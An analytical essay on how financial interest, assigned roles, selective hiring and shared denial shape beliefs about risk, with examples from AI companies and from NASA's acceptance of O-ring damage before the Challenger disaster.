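*Self-Persuasion*, a 2022 study by Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi, examined beliefs about the world rather than confidence about a test score. It followed international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side to defend. The debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their assigned side, and to think that side had the stronger case. The researchers paid for accurate answers about the facts, and raising the payment tenfold did not remove the bias, which suggests the debaters weren't merely staying in character. Listening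 to the other side's arguments for an hour didn't remove it either. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they appeared in experienced debaters, who have often had to argue for things they don't believe and might have been expected to be immune.

### The objection from prior beliefs

Since the 1970s, sceptics have argued that findings of this kind need not involve motives. People may reach a flattering or convenient conclusion because it is more plausible given what they already believe. Kunda considered this the most damaging criticism of the earlier research, and it is still a good one.

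Different prior beliefs can produce what looks like motivated reasoning. Suppose an insider at an AI company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a certain release is safe, and an outside critic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Both read a report that calls it dangerous. Neither knows whether the report's authors are competent, and both start at 50 per cent on that question. Competent authors get the answer right nine times out of ten, and incompetent ones get it right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the insider should now think it only 34 per cent likely that the authors are competent, while the critic should think it 60 per cent likely. Both have reasoned correctly, and neither wants a particular answer, but an observer would see the insider dismissing bad news as shoddy work.

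The insider should also become less confident that the release is safe, dropping from 80 to about 63 per cent. A person who rejects report after report and never becomes less confident is harder to defend. But outsiders can rarely tell how far someone's confidence should have fallen.

This objection is strongest against studies that compare people who already disagreed, such as supporters and opponents of the death penalty reading the same research. It is much weaker against the experiments with the motorcycle case, the company sale and the debates, because they assigned people to sides at random. Being told to play the plaintiff is not evidence about a road accident, so it gives nobody a reason to expect a larger award. The caffeine experiment did not assign people at random, but its results partly answer the objection. If heavy consumers doubted the article only because caffeine had never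 harmed them, the men should have doubted it too.

Random assignment can't settle whether people's wishes cause the bias. Someone who has spent half an hour inventing arguments for the plaintiff may simply judge by the arguments that come to mind. Spamann prefers the name "role-induced bias" for this reason, and credits Engel and Glöckner with the observation that the bias persists after people have given up the role, and with it any motive for distortion. The small effect of pay in the company-sale experiment also supports this explanation. In favour of motives, Kunda cited evidence that people who argue against their own opinions change their minds only if they feel some discomfort that they can't blame on something else. If they think a pill is making them tense, for example, their opinions don't change. A purely intellectual process should not depend on how people explain their discomfort.

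Money and years of arguing one side's case probably both change what a person believes. Which of them is responsible matters less to someone judging an AI company's claims than it does to psychologists, because either way the belief is sincere and leans towards the speaker's side. It matters more when choosing a remedy. If money is the cause, taking away an executive's shares should help. If the cause is years of arguing one side, her judgement may stay the same without the shares, and having her write out the case for delay might be more useful.

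### From students to executives

Most of the people in these experiments were young, the sums were a few dollars, and each experiment ended within hours. An executive at a leading AI company may hold shares worth millions and have defended early release for years. The experiments don't establish that these differences make the effect of a financial interest on her beliefs much stronger.

Larger stakes give an AI executive more to gain from believing that a release is safe, but also far more to lose if it isn't, including her reputation and possibly her freedom. Moore and colleagues thought the most serious limitation of their studies was that none of their participants risked punishment for fraud. They doubted that such risks would cancel the bias in real life, because the rewards of pleasing a client are immediate and the punishments are distant and unlikely. The same seems true of launching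 a model. Nobody has run an experiment in which the participants stood to make a fortune.

Experience doesn't appear to protect people much from this kind of bias. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people with extensive experience of their assigned role were too optimistic about the result. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which working physicians and financial planners showed motivated bias about conflict-of-interest rules for their own professions. Mortgage bankers bought homes for themselves near the top of the American housing boom, which suggests that risking your own money doesn't prevent the bias either.

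Evidence from real disputes has a different weakness. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reported similar biases about fairness in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The negotiators were experienced and had a lot at stake. But they were not randomly assigned to their sides, and, as Autor points out, their statements may have been strategic. The setting is closer to that of an AI company than a laboratory experiment is, but that realism also makes it harder to tell what people believed from what they said to gain an advantage.

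We also know little about how this bias changes over time. Spamann's students were no more biased after knowing their roles for five days than after half an hour, so the bias may develop quickly and then stop growing. But years of public commitment, among colleagues who have made the same commitment, may strengthen it in a way that five days cannot. The students could also forget the exercise once it ended, while an executive who changed her mind would have to explain a decade of her own decisions.

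Kunda reviewed experiments in which people reasoned more carefully because they expected to have to justify their judgements, but this worked only when they knew it before they saw the evidence. An AI company that sets a launch date and then convenes a safety review is probably too late to get much of this benefit. Moore and colleagues also note that people who answer to someone with known preferences tend to move towards those preferences, and an AI executive answers to investors as well as regulators.

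Finally, these results are all differences between groups, so they cannot show that any one law student's prediction was biased. Spamann adds that the bias may even have made one side's predictions more accurate, by offsetting an error in the other direction.

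## How hiring, departures and shared denial shape a company's consensus

The experiments on motivated reasoning all test for a shift in one person's judgement. A company can reach a slanted consensus without anyone's judgement shifting, if people who already hold a convenient view are more likely to join and stay. Each of them may have formed an honest estimate from decent evidence, and would hold it even if the company did not exist.

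*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, which Vojta Kovarik posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, describes several ways a company could gamble with the world's survival even if every employee would rather not and no villain is in charge. Kovarik started from the observation that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances. Suppose that releasing an AI system carries a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world, and that holding it back will certainly cost the company 20 per cent of its market share. Release is the better business decision, because a 10 per cent chance of losing everything is a smaller loss on average than a certain loss of 20 per cent. Kovarik did not claim to know how much each mechanism matters in real AI companies, and allowed that the overall effect there could even favour responsible behaviour.

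### Hiring and departures

Suppose the true risk of a project is 10 per cent, and ten researchers who might work on it put the risk at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 per cent. Their average estimate is correct, but only those who put the risk at 8 per cent or below are willing to join the company. It hires those four. Their honest estimates average 5 per cent, half the true risk, while those of the six who stay away average just over 13 per cent.

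These four would pass the usual test for motivated reasoning, because each of them would believe the same thing with nothing to gain. The bias comes entirely from who joined, and it makes agreement among colleagues weaker evidence than it seems. A researcher at the company would find that everyone at work puts the risk at 8 per cent or below even if the true risk were much higher, because anyone with a higher estimate would be working somewhere else. She may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation of her own view.

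Departures can hide bad news in a similar way. If an accident leads all four employees to raise their estimates by four points, to 6, 8, 10 and 12, their average rises from 5 to 9. If the two above 8 then resign, the average falls to 7, so the company's consensus has risen by only two points although each employee's estimate rose by four. New recruits, who would also be at 8 or below, might lower it further. An outsider could learn more from the two resignations than from asking the people who stayed, which is one reason real resignations from AI companies attract so much attention.

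All this assumes that the true risk is 10 per cent. If it is 5, the six who stayed away were too gloomy and the company has hired the people with the best judgement. So selection makes the staff's agreement weak evidence that the company's consensus is right, but doesn't show that it is wrong. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since a company known for worrying about AI may attract worriers. None of this requires asking candidates about risk. Kovarik pointed out in the discussion below the post that the same filter could operate through something as vague as "culture fit".

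### Dissenters and divided information

Some people will join despite their doubts, or develop doubts later. Kovarik treats their position as a coordination problem. If ten engineers all want to delay a launch that depends on their work, they can stop it by all refusing to continue. If only one refuses, the company moves her to another job and replaces her, and the launch goes ahead anyway. Unless she can rely on the other nine, going along seems rational, and the others are in the same situation. All ten therefore carry on, and each sees nine colleagues who appear to have no objection.

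This overstates how easily a company can replace people. Kovarik noted that a refusal still causes delay, and that the replacement is probably less skilled, since otherwise the company would have hired that person first. Kovarik therefore advised employees not to go along with things they oppose.

A company can also divide up the information that would cause alarm. Kovarik imagined a danger that people would recognise only if they knew three facts, each held by a different team. If the teams rarely talk, everyone can truthfully say they know of no serious problem. When this happens without anyone hiding anything, it is called structural secrecy.

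### One insider's account

An OpenAI employee who writes under the name leogao replied to Kovarik's post with guesses about which of these mechanisms operate at the company. The reply is one insider's account of one company and includes no figures, but outsiders rarely get anything as specific.

According to leogao, selective hiring at OpenAI is "very real". Many people who worry about human extinction from AI refuse to join, and those who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. The vast majority of the staff, leogao said, did not see extinction as a serious possibility, and most probably did not take AGI very seriously either. Another commenter called this insane, given what the heads of AI companies say in public, and asked whether discussing it was taboo. But leogao thought it was normal, because for most people a job is just a job. The average employee of a self-driving car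 company probably has no strong beliefs about the future of self-driving cars. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year that leogao had worked there, and groups of recruits from Google or Amazon had brought their old employers' cultures with them. If leogao is right, many employees have no view on the safety argument for early release because they have never given it much thought.

Divided information seemed less important to leogao, at least so far. Teams in large companies don't talk to each other by default, but leogao doubted that this determined whether many people were worried. OpenAI also didn't generally fire people for caring about extinction. With one disputed exception, those who left had mostly felt sidelined or unhappy. A commenter objected that the company has actively filtered out worried people if they refuse to join and those already inside feel sidelined. That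 describes the result fairly, but it doesn't establish that anyone intended it.

The reply also described how OpenAI rewards research. Alignment work gets a huge boost if the people proposing it can argue that it will make models more capable or prevent an embarrassing failure in a model the public already uses. Abstract work with no obvious use has a harder time. This could affect the evidence for iterative deployment. Even if every example is genuine, a company that mostly pays for safety research on its current products will collect many examples of what it learned from releasing them and few of what it might have learned some other way.

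In leogao's view, quite a few people at OpenAI, especially senior ones, no longer work for money and instead want to achieve something great in machine learning or help shape the future. This is consistent with the small effect of pay in the company-sale experiment.

Employees have some reason to defend their employer, and the remarks about dismissals are convenient for OpenAI. The claim that most of the staff do not take extinction seriously doesn't help the company, so it probably deserves more weight. But leogao had not polled anyone, and OpenAI has changed a good deal since 2025.

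### "Someone worse would do it"

According to leogao, people at OpenAI do justify their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't, and that another company would carry on if OpenAI stopped. Another reply to the post suggested that a more hopeful version of this belief matters at least as much as any pressure on dissenters. In this version, employees accept that their company is doing something risky but sincerely think it is safer than the company that would replace it. They reason that a leading company can argue for good policies, pay for cheap safety measures that a rival would not bother with, and show everyone else how cheap those measures are. The commenter was unsure how mistaken this reasoning was, but found it worrying that so many people at so many AI companies believed it about their own.

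The staff of competing AI companies can't all be right to think they are safer than whoever would replace them, but most of them can be. Suppose four companies of equal size have a 4, 8, 12 and 16 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that when one closes, the others divide its business equally. If the 8 per cent company closes, its business goes to rivals whose average risk is about 10.7 per cent, so its staff were right. If the 12 per cent company closes, its rivals' average risk is about 9.3 per cent, so its staff were wrong. But if a closing company's business always went to its most reckless rival, the staff of three of the four companies would be right.

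Whether the justification works depends on who the replacement would be, and nobody can observe that in advance. Kunda's work would suggest that this uncertainty makes the flattering answer easier to believe. The argument also sets no minimum standard, because it supports a company with a 12 per cent chance of disaster as long as its likely replacement has a 13 per cent chance. It also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a company's presence makes its competitors hurry, in which case closing it would reduce the danger from all of them.

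None of this makes the belief insincere. An employee can think her company should keep going while the others do, and still wish that every company would stop.

### When denial spreads from one person to another

Hiring and departures change who is in a company without changing what any of them thinks. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) described one way colleagues can change each other's beliefs. In his model, this happens because people feel hope or dread while they wait to learn the outcome. This differs from ordinary conformity because everyone receives the same warning, so nobody has to infer what others know from their behavior, and nobody is rewarded for doing what others do.

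Suppose, in a simplified case, that a warning arrives about a joint project. An employee who takes it seriously feels dread, which is as bad for her as half of the loss she expects. If she ignores the warning, she avoids the dread but makes bad decisions that leave her 3 units worse off.

- If her colleagues heed the warning, the project's failure will cost her 2. Denial would save her 1 in dread and cost her 3, so she faces the facts.
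- If her colleagues ignore the warning, they will press on and make the failure much worse, costing her 10. Denial now saves her 5 in dread and still costs 3, so she joins them.

The same person with the same warning is a realist in one company and in denial in the other. If her loss rises steadily with the share of colleagues in denial, she switches to denial when that share passes one half. Denial also leaves everyone worse off. Among realists, each person suffers a loss of 2 and dread of 1, for a total of 3. Where everyone is in denial, each person loses 10 from the failure and 3 from her own bad decisions, for a total of 13. But nobody there gains by facing the facts alone, because she would still lose 10 from the failure and would also suffer dread of 5, for a total of 15.

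Bénabou called this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It depends on whether other people's denial does harm. If their optimism helps, as it often does in a sports team, denial is self-limiting, because colleagues who keep trying in spite of bad news make that news less bad and easier to accept.

In the full model, each person decides whether to put effort into a project. The effort is worth θ_H if the project is sound and θ_L if it is not, and θ_L is negative when pressing on does harm. Let *q* be the chance, before any warning, that the project is sound, and let 1 − α be the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues. Both shared realism and shared denial can then sustain themselves, for some range of sensitivity to hope and dread, if

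(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

The left side represents how tempted a person would be to deny bad news whatever her colleagues did. The right side represents how much their denial harms her. If the project has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, and is worth 10 if it is and −10 if it isn't, the left side is 2 and the right side is 10 × (1 − α). So both outcomes are possible once colleagues account for more than a fifth of each person's payoff.

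In the main version of Bénabou's model, people know that they tend to explain away bad news, and they allow for it. But if they explain away every warning, they can infer nothing from having no warning in mind, so they remain at the 90 per cent confidence they started with. They can't fully enjoy good news either, because they would feel much the same if the news had been bad.

In this model, leaders have the most influence. When a manager's mistakes can cost employees their jobs, but an employee's mistakes hardly affect the manager, employees tend to adopt the manager's realism or denial. Bénabou also cited a 2005 model by Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. The two processes could easily reinforce each other, with hiring bringing in people who agree with the chief executive and denial spreading to those who don't.

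Bénabou expected denial to be most common in organisations that work on new and complex technology, with a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster. That describes a leading AI company well. He also expected it where people have few ways out, and he included problems such as global warming, since no individual has much power to affect them. AI risk fits this condition even though AI researchers can easily find other jobs, because an engineer who leaves OpenAI would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by OpenAI or one of its rivals.

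Bénabou argued that once people in denial have committed themselves to a project, they may refuse to listen to someone who reminds them of a warning, or even punish that person. But the same people would be wise to agree on protections for whistle-blowers before any bad news arrives, because these protections make denial harder to keep up later.

The evidence for the theory is fairly good where individuals are concerned. In experiments by Eil and Rao that Bénabou cites, people who received information about how they ranked in intelligence or attractiveness responded too little to bad news and about correctly to good news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact rank. The evidence for whole companies is much thinner. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm, and relied on case studies. In one of the more telling cases, banks kept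 large amounts of their own mortgage-backed securities before the crash of 2008. Their analysts understood fairly well what would happen to these assets if house prices fell, but thought a fall very unlikely.

Bénabou's model may not fit AI companies well, even though they also describe disasters in some detail while continuing to build. The warning in his model is clear, while the evidence about advanced AI is ambiguous enough that an optimist may simply be reading it differently. The people in his model must also feel some dread, or they have nothing to escape from. If leogao is right that most of OpenAI's staff rarely think about extinction, denial is a poor explanation for them. It might fit their leaders better, though several leaders have issued warnings themselves, which people in denial would be unlikely to do.

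### What surveys of researchers can show

If AI companies mostly hired people who think AI is safe, their researchers would probably rate its risks lower than university researchers do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers in 2023 on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and on how good or bad the overall effects of human-level AI would be. A year later, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared how much experts in companies and universities trusted those in charge of the technology.

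| Question | Companies | Universities | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Median chance that the overall effect is extremely good | 12.75% | 10% | Grace and colleagues |
| Median chance that it is extremely bad | 5% | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% | Pew Research Center |
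| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 48% | 56% | Pew Research Center |

The equal medians for extinction are evidence against strong selection by belief in the industry as a whole. In the invented example, the medians would have been 5 and 13 per cent. Company researchers do seem more optimistic about AI's benefits, and an employee who expects larger benefits has an honest reason to want them sooner, even if she agrees with a university colleague about the dangers.

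The two groups differ most in their trust in companies. The gap is 21 points for companies and only 8 for government, so company staff are not just more trusting in general. They may have joined because they trusted the industry, come to trust it after joining, or seen careful work there that outsiders can't see. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a single survey. They would need to question people before they took their jobs and again a few years later. A gap that existed from the start would point to selection, and one that grew would point to the job, but researchers still wouldn't know from the growth alone whether motivated reasoning or better information had caused it.

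A larger survey had similarly mixed results. *What are AI researchers worried about* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Those in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But about 3 per cent of researchers in both industry and academia named extinction as their greatest worry about AI, as *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* (Karanam) reports. Company researchers were also more likely to name hype (7 per cent against 4), which would be surprising if they had absorbed their employers' marketing. Fewer than 8 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

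These surveys also count anyone who works for a company as part of industry. A researcher at a bank or a carmaker has little in common with someone who decides when to release a new OpenAI model, so the average could hide strong selection at a few leading companies. The surveys did not compare views on whether early release is safer, which is a different question from how likely extinction is.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at leading AI companies and four who used to work at them. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path, through steady improvements, to AI that does AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The case for early release also assumes steady improvement, although many interviewees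 thought that automated research could eventually lead to explosive growth.

Some of the company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. This selects for the belief that AI will be very powerful, not for the belief that it will be safe. Company staff also said that they often discussed the dangers and that their leaders encouraged this, which is hard to reconcile with leogao's impression that most people at OpenAI don't take extinction seriously. Both accounts could be accurate, since leogao was describing the whole staff and Field and colleagues spoke to a few researchers who had agreed to discuss the subject. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, and the sample was not random.

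Experience may also explain part of the difference. A former researcher at one of the leading companies said that people inside the labs had watched models improve for years and seen earlier objections turn out to be false. That would make their confidence well-founded, at least about capabilities. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". University researchers also face pressure from their careers and colleagues, so a gap between their views and a company's could come from bias on either side.

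## How competent engineers came to accept a growing danger before the Challenger launch

Researchers can seldom follow an organisation's beliefs about one danger from year to year, because organisations rarely let outsiders read their records. The Challenger accident is an exception. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission then asked NASA, the American space agency, for every document it had on the booster rockets that caused the accident. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, spent years with these documents and came to think that managers had sincerely believed it was safe to fly. The commission's report had left many readers thinking that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) made famous the term "normalization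 of deviance", the process by which an organisation comes to accept a departure from its own safety standard as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

### The history of the seals

Two booster rockets, built in segments by Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, helped lift each shuttle. In each field joint, where two segments met, a pair of rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside. The nozzle had similar rings, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, much less burn them. NASA's rules also required most systems on the Shuttle to be fail-safe, meaning that the mission could still end safely if one part failed. In the joints, the second ring was the backup.

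Engineers had doubts about the backup ring before the Shuttle first flew. In 1977, they filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. They had expected the pressure to close the joint, but it opened by as much as 0.052 inches, so the backup ring might lose contact with the metal. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble, but engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, did. A Marshall memo of January 1979 called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". NASA fitted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

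These were the flights that mattered most afterwards:

| Flight | Joint temperature | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 70°F | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a field-joint ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | 57°F | Burned rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
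| 15th, January 1985 | 53°F | Gas had passed the first ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a backup ring | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| 17th, April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup had burned too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| 22nd, October 1985 | 75°F | Gas had passed the first ring in two field joints | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |

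In all, hot gas reached field-joint rings on seven of the 24 flights before Challenger's last, or on 14 flights counting the nozzle joints.

NASA waived its rule about backups first. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not rely on the second ring once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew. The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so NASA official Michael Weeks signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Weeks later said that people had thought the boosters "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Several managers still believed that the backup would work unless the parts fit together badly, although the waiver did not mention that exception.

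Next, in early 1984, engineers gave up the expectation that gas would never burn the rings and began to accept erosion of up to 0.090 inches. Thiokol had calculated that gas could remove at most that much from a ring, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5 per cent.

But the calculation assumed that the ring had sealed. In April 1985 one did not, and it eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. Thiokol reasonably blamed a leak test run at too low a pressure, at which the putty could hide a bad ring, and prescribed a stronger test. But stronger tests also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later answered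 "That is correct" when a member of the commission suggested that NASA had seen more damage than its maximum and simply decided it could tolerate that as well.

By now some engineers were very worried. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice president in writing of a catastrophe and "loss of human life" if the same failure happened in a field joint. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that others were holding up the team working on a repair. In December Thiokol asked NASA to take the problem off its list of open issues, even though the repair was unfinished. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, told the commission he wrote it "because I was asked to do it."

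### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's scheduled launch time. Boisjoly feared that a cold ring would take longer to seal and might fail too late for the backup to take over. Cold rubber is stiff, and he compared sealing the gap with it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring failed within 0.17 seconds of ignition, the backup would probably seal. After that the joint would be opening, and by a third of a second the backup had only a slight chance of sealing. In bench tests the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

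That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. People in the room with Mulloy heard him ask when Thiokol wanted him to launch, "next April?" When Rogers Commission members asked about this, Mulloy said the quotation lacked its context. Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and he wanted to know whether the data justified it.

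Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Then Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that if it failed, the backup would be in position. NASA accepted the recommendation, and none of the officials with the final say over the launch heard about the argument. The next morning, the joints were at about 31°F when the seals in one of them failed.

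Boisjoly had admitted on the call that he could not quantify his concern. Someone had pointed out that gas also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. But the people on the call considered only flights with damage. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found field-joint damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300 (35 of the 10,626 possible sets of four flights).

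The stronger leak test might explain part of this, since all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it in the field joints. If we count only the 15 flights from then on, the chance is still about 1 in 90. Both figures make the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because anyone who looks for a pattern after an accident is likely to find one, but the people on the call could have found this one the night before the launch.

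### One in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, collected estimates of how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the Shuttle and its crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

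Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not choose between them. NASA might have been cynically assuring the government of its perfection to keep its funding. Or the managers might have been mistaken about the figure but "sincerely believed it to be true", in which case they were hardly communicating with their own engineers (reprinted in Laboratorium, 2003).

Richard Feynman thought NASA was playing "a kind of Russian roulette", lowering its standards a little each time because it had got away with it the time before. The safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence that the risk was low. If the true risk of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss was about 79 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, the chance was almost 100 per cent. Someone who initially thought the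 two figures equally likely should have given the managers' figure only a 56 per cent chance of being right after all 24 flights. The Shuttle's final record, two losses in 135 flights, was much closer to the engineers' estimate.

### How Vaughan changed her mind

Vaughan went looking for misconduct. She had written about corporate crime and wanted a case in which an organisation had broken rules under pressure. From the commission's report, as she said in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, it looked like "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". The phrase echoes Robert Kagan and John Scholz, two political scientists who in 1984 described the company as amoral calculator. Such a company knowingly breaks safety rules when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. (They also described companies that break rules on principle or through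 incompetence.)

Vaughan (2004) recounted in *Theorizing disaster* that her first hypothesis lasted about a year. She traced the three most controversial violations identified by the commission through the archive and found that all three actions had followed NASA's own rules. When Mulloy waived the launch constraint, for instance, the commissioners thought he had ignored it. At NASA, though, a launch constraint meant that an item got an extra review before flight, and a waiver was a signed document recording an exception after that review. Feynman had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the papers on the boosters, but Vaughan found the same words in the papers on other parts of the Shuttle. She then found the reason in a 1981 document. NASA regarded the whole vehicle as experimental and required engineers to state before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

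Her most important finding was that the same engineers who opposed the launch on January 27 had written the earlier analyses that called the erosion acceptable. Boisjoly himself had agreed, before that night, that it was safe to keep flying. The commission, by contrast, had described managers who overrode worried engineers for years. The engineers' acceptance of the damage is good evidence of sincerity, because they had less reason than managers to care about the schedule and plenty of reason to fear a fire in the joint.

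Some of Vaughan's corrections are less convincing. She complained that the commission had misreported a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, as calling the design unacceptable, when Ray had said that making "no change" to it would be unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the history of the joint reports the memo as she does, and adds that Ray also wrote the much harsher memo of 1979. Vaughan also argued that Boisjoly's "catastrophe" was an official category, which NASA used for over 700 parts, so his readers did not hear it as an alarm. They may have taken it that way, but in the same memo Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which the category did not require him to say.

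Marshall seems to have broken at least one rule. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. The people at that level apparently never knew about this constraint.

### The three parts of her theory

If nobody deliberately traded safety for other goals, Vaughan had to explain why capable people kept accepting more damage and why no one outside the group stopped them. Her explanation has three parts.

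Vaughan called the first the production of culture, meaning the way a working group builds shared beliefs through its own decisions. The engineers and managers repeatedly found a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, reviewed the evidence, decided that the risk was acceptable and launched. When the Shuttle came back, that decision became a precedent. At the next review, they asked whether the new damage was within their experience, which now included the old damage. She described the result as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Each step was small and came with an analysis, so no one had to decide whether to go from no erosion to 0.171 inches.

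The culture of production explains why the group's decisions kept favouring flight. Congress and the White House had cut the Shuttle's budget and expected it to run like a business, so NASA sped up its launches and watched its costs. Such production pressure, which can come from schedules, rivals or investors, makes safety checks look like obstacles. In Vaughan's account, nobody had to order the engineers to take this pressure into account. Their training had taught them that every design is a compromise between safety, cost and time, and at NASA they could see colleagues working through the night to meet launch dates. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because if a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings."

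He was describing a choice about money, but he did not see it as a choice between money and lives. He thought the parachutes were the serious problem. An amoral calculator would have known the joints were dangerous and weighed that danger against the money.

Vaughan's third idea is structural secrecy, which at NASA came from hierarchy as well as the division of labour. NASA reviewed each flight at four levels. Engineers at the lowest level argued for a day over thick packs of charts, but at the top level they had ten minutes and two pages. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall mentioned that low temperature had made a leak more likely. The one-page version for headquarters left temperature out. NASA's safety inspectors didn't help much either, because they mostly heard about problems that engineers had already decided were serious.

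Even people with all the facts could misread them as they arrived. When O-rings were damaged on one flight but not the next, a repair seemed to have worked. Damage in freak weather seemed unlikely to recur, and after 1984 damage was so common that it looked like normal operation.

### The case that managers knew

The people who argued against the launch remembered a sudden reversal in the burden of proof. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that NASA's side had made the engineers prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe to fly, when they usually had to prove it was safe. Lund, who had changed his recommendation, agreed. He said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, and that he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with NASA's managers while his colleagues conferred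 in Utah. He told them that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight in conditions the motor was not qualified for.

Thiokol also had a strong reason to please NASA. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that the company might lose the booster contract to a competitor over the seals. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

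Charles Perrow, a sociologist best known for his theory that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems, made the general objection in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He thought the launch decision was an exercise of organisational power, and that Vaughan had explained it by culture instead. Lund changed his mind after his boss told him to think like a manager, with an unhappy customer waiting on the line, and not because of a shared belief about acceptable risk. Boisjoly had a related objection, telling Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." He was the only one of her interviewees who objected to her interpretation when she sent them the manuscript.

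Vaughan can reply that the commission heard a selective account of the argument. Of the 15 working engineers on the call, only the seven who opposed the launch testified. Boisjoly said that nobody in the room at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching, but that some had since told him they supported the decision. NASA was also not simply in a hurry, since it had already delayed this flight three times and the one before it seven times. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once caused a two-month delay themselves.

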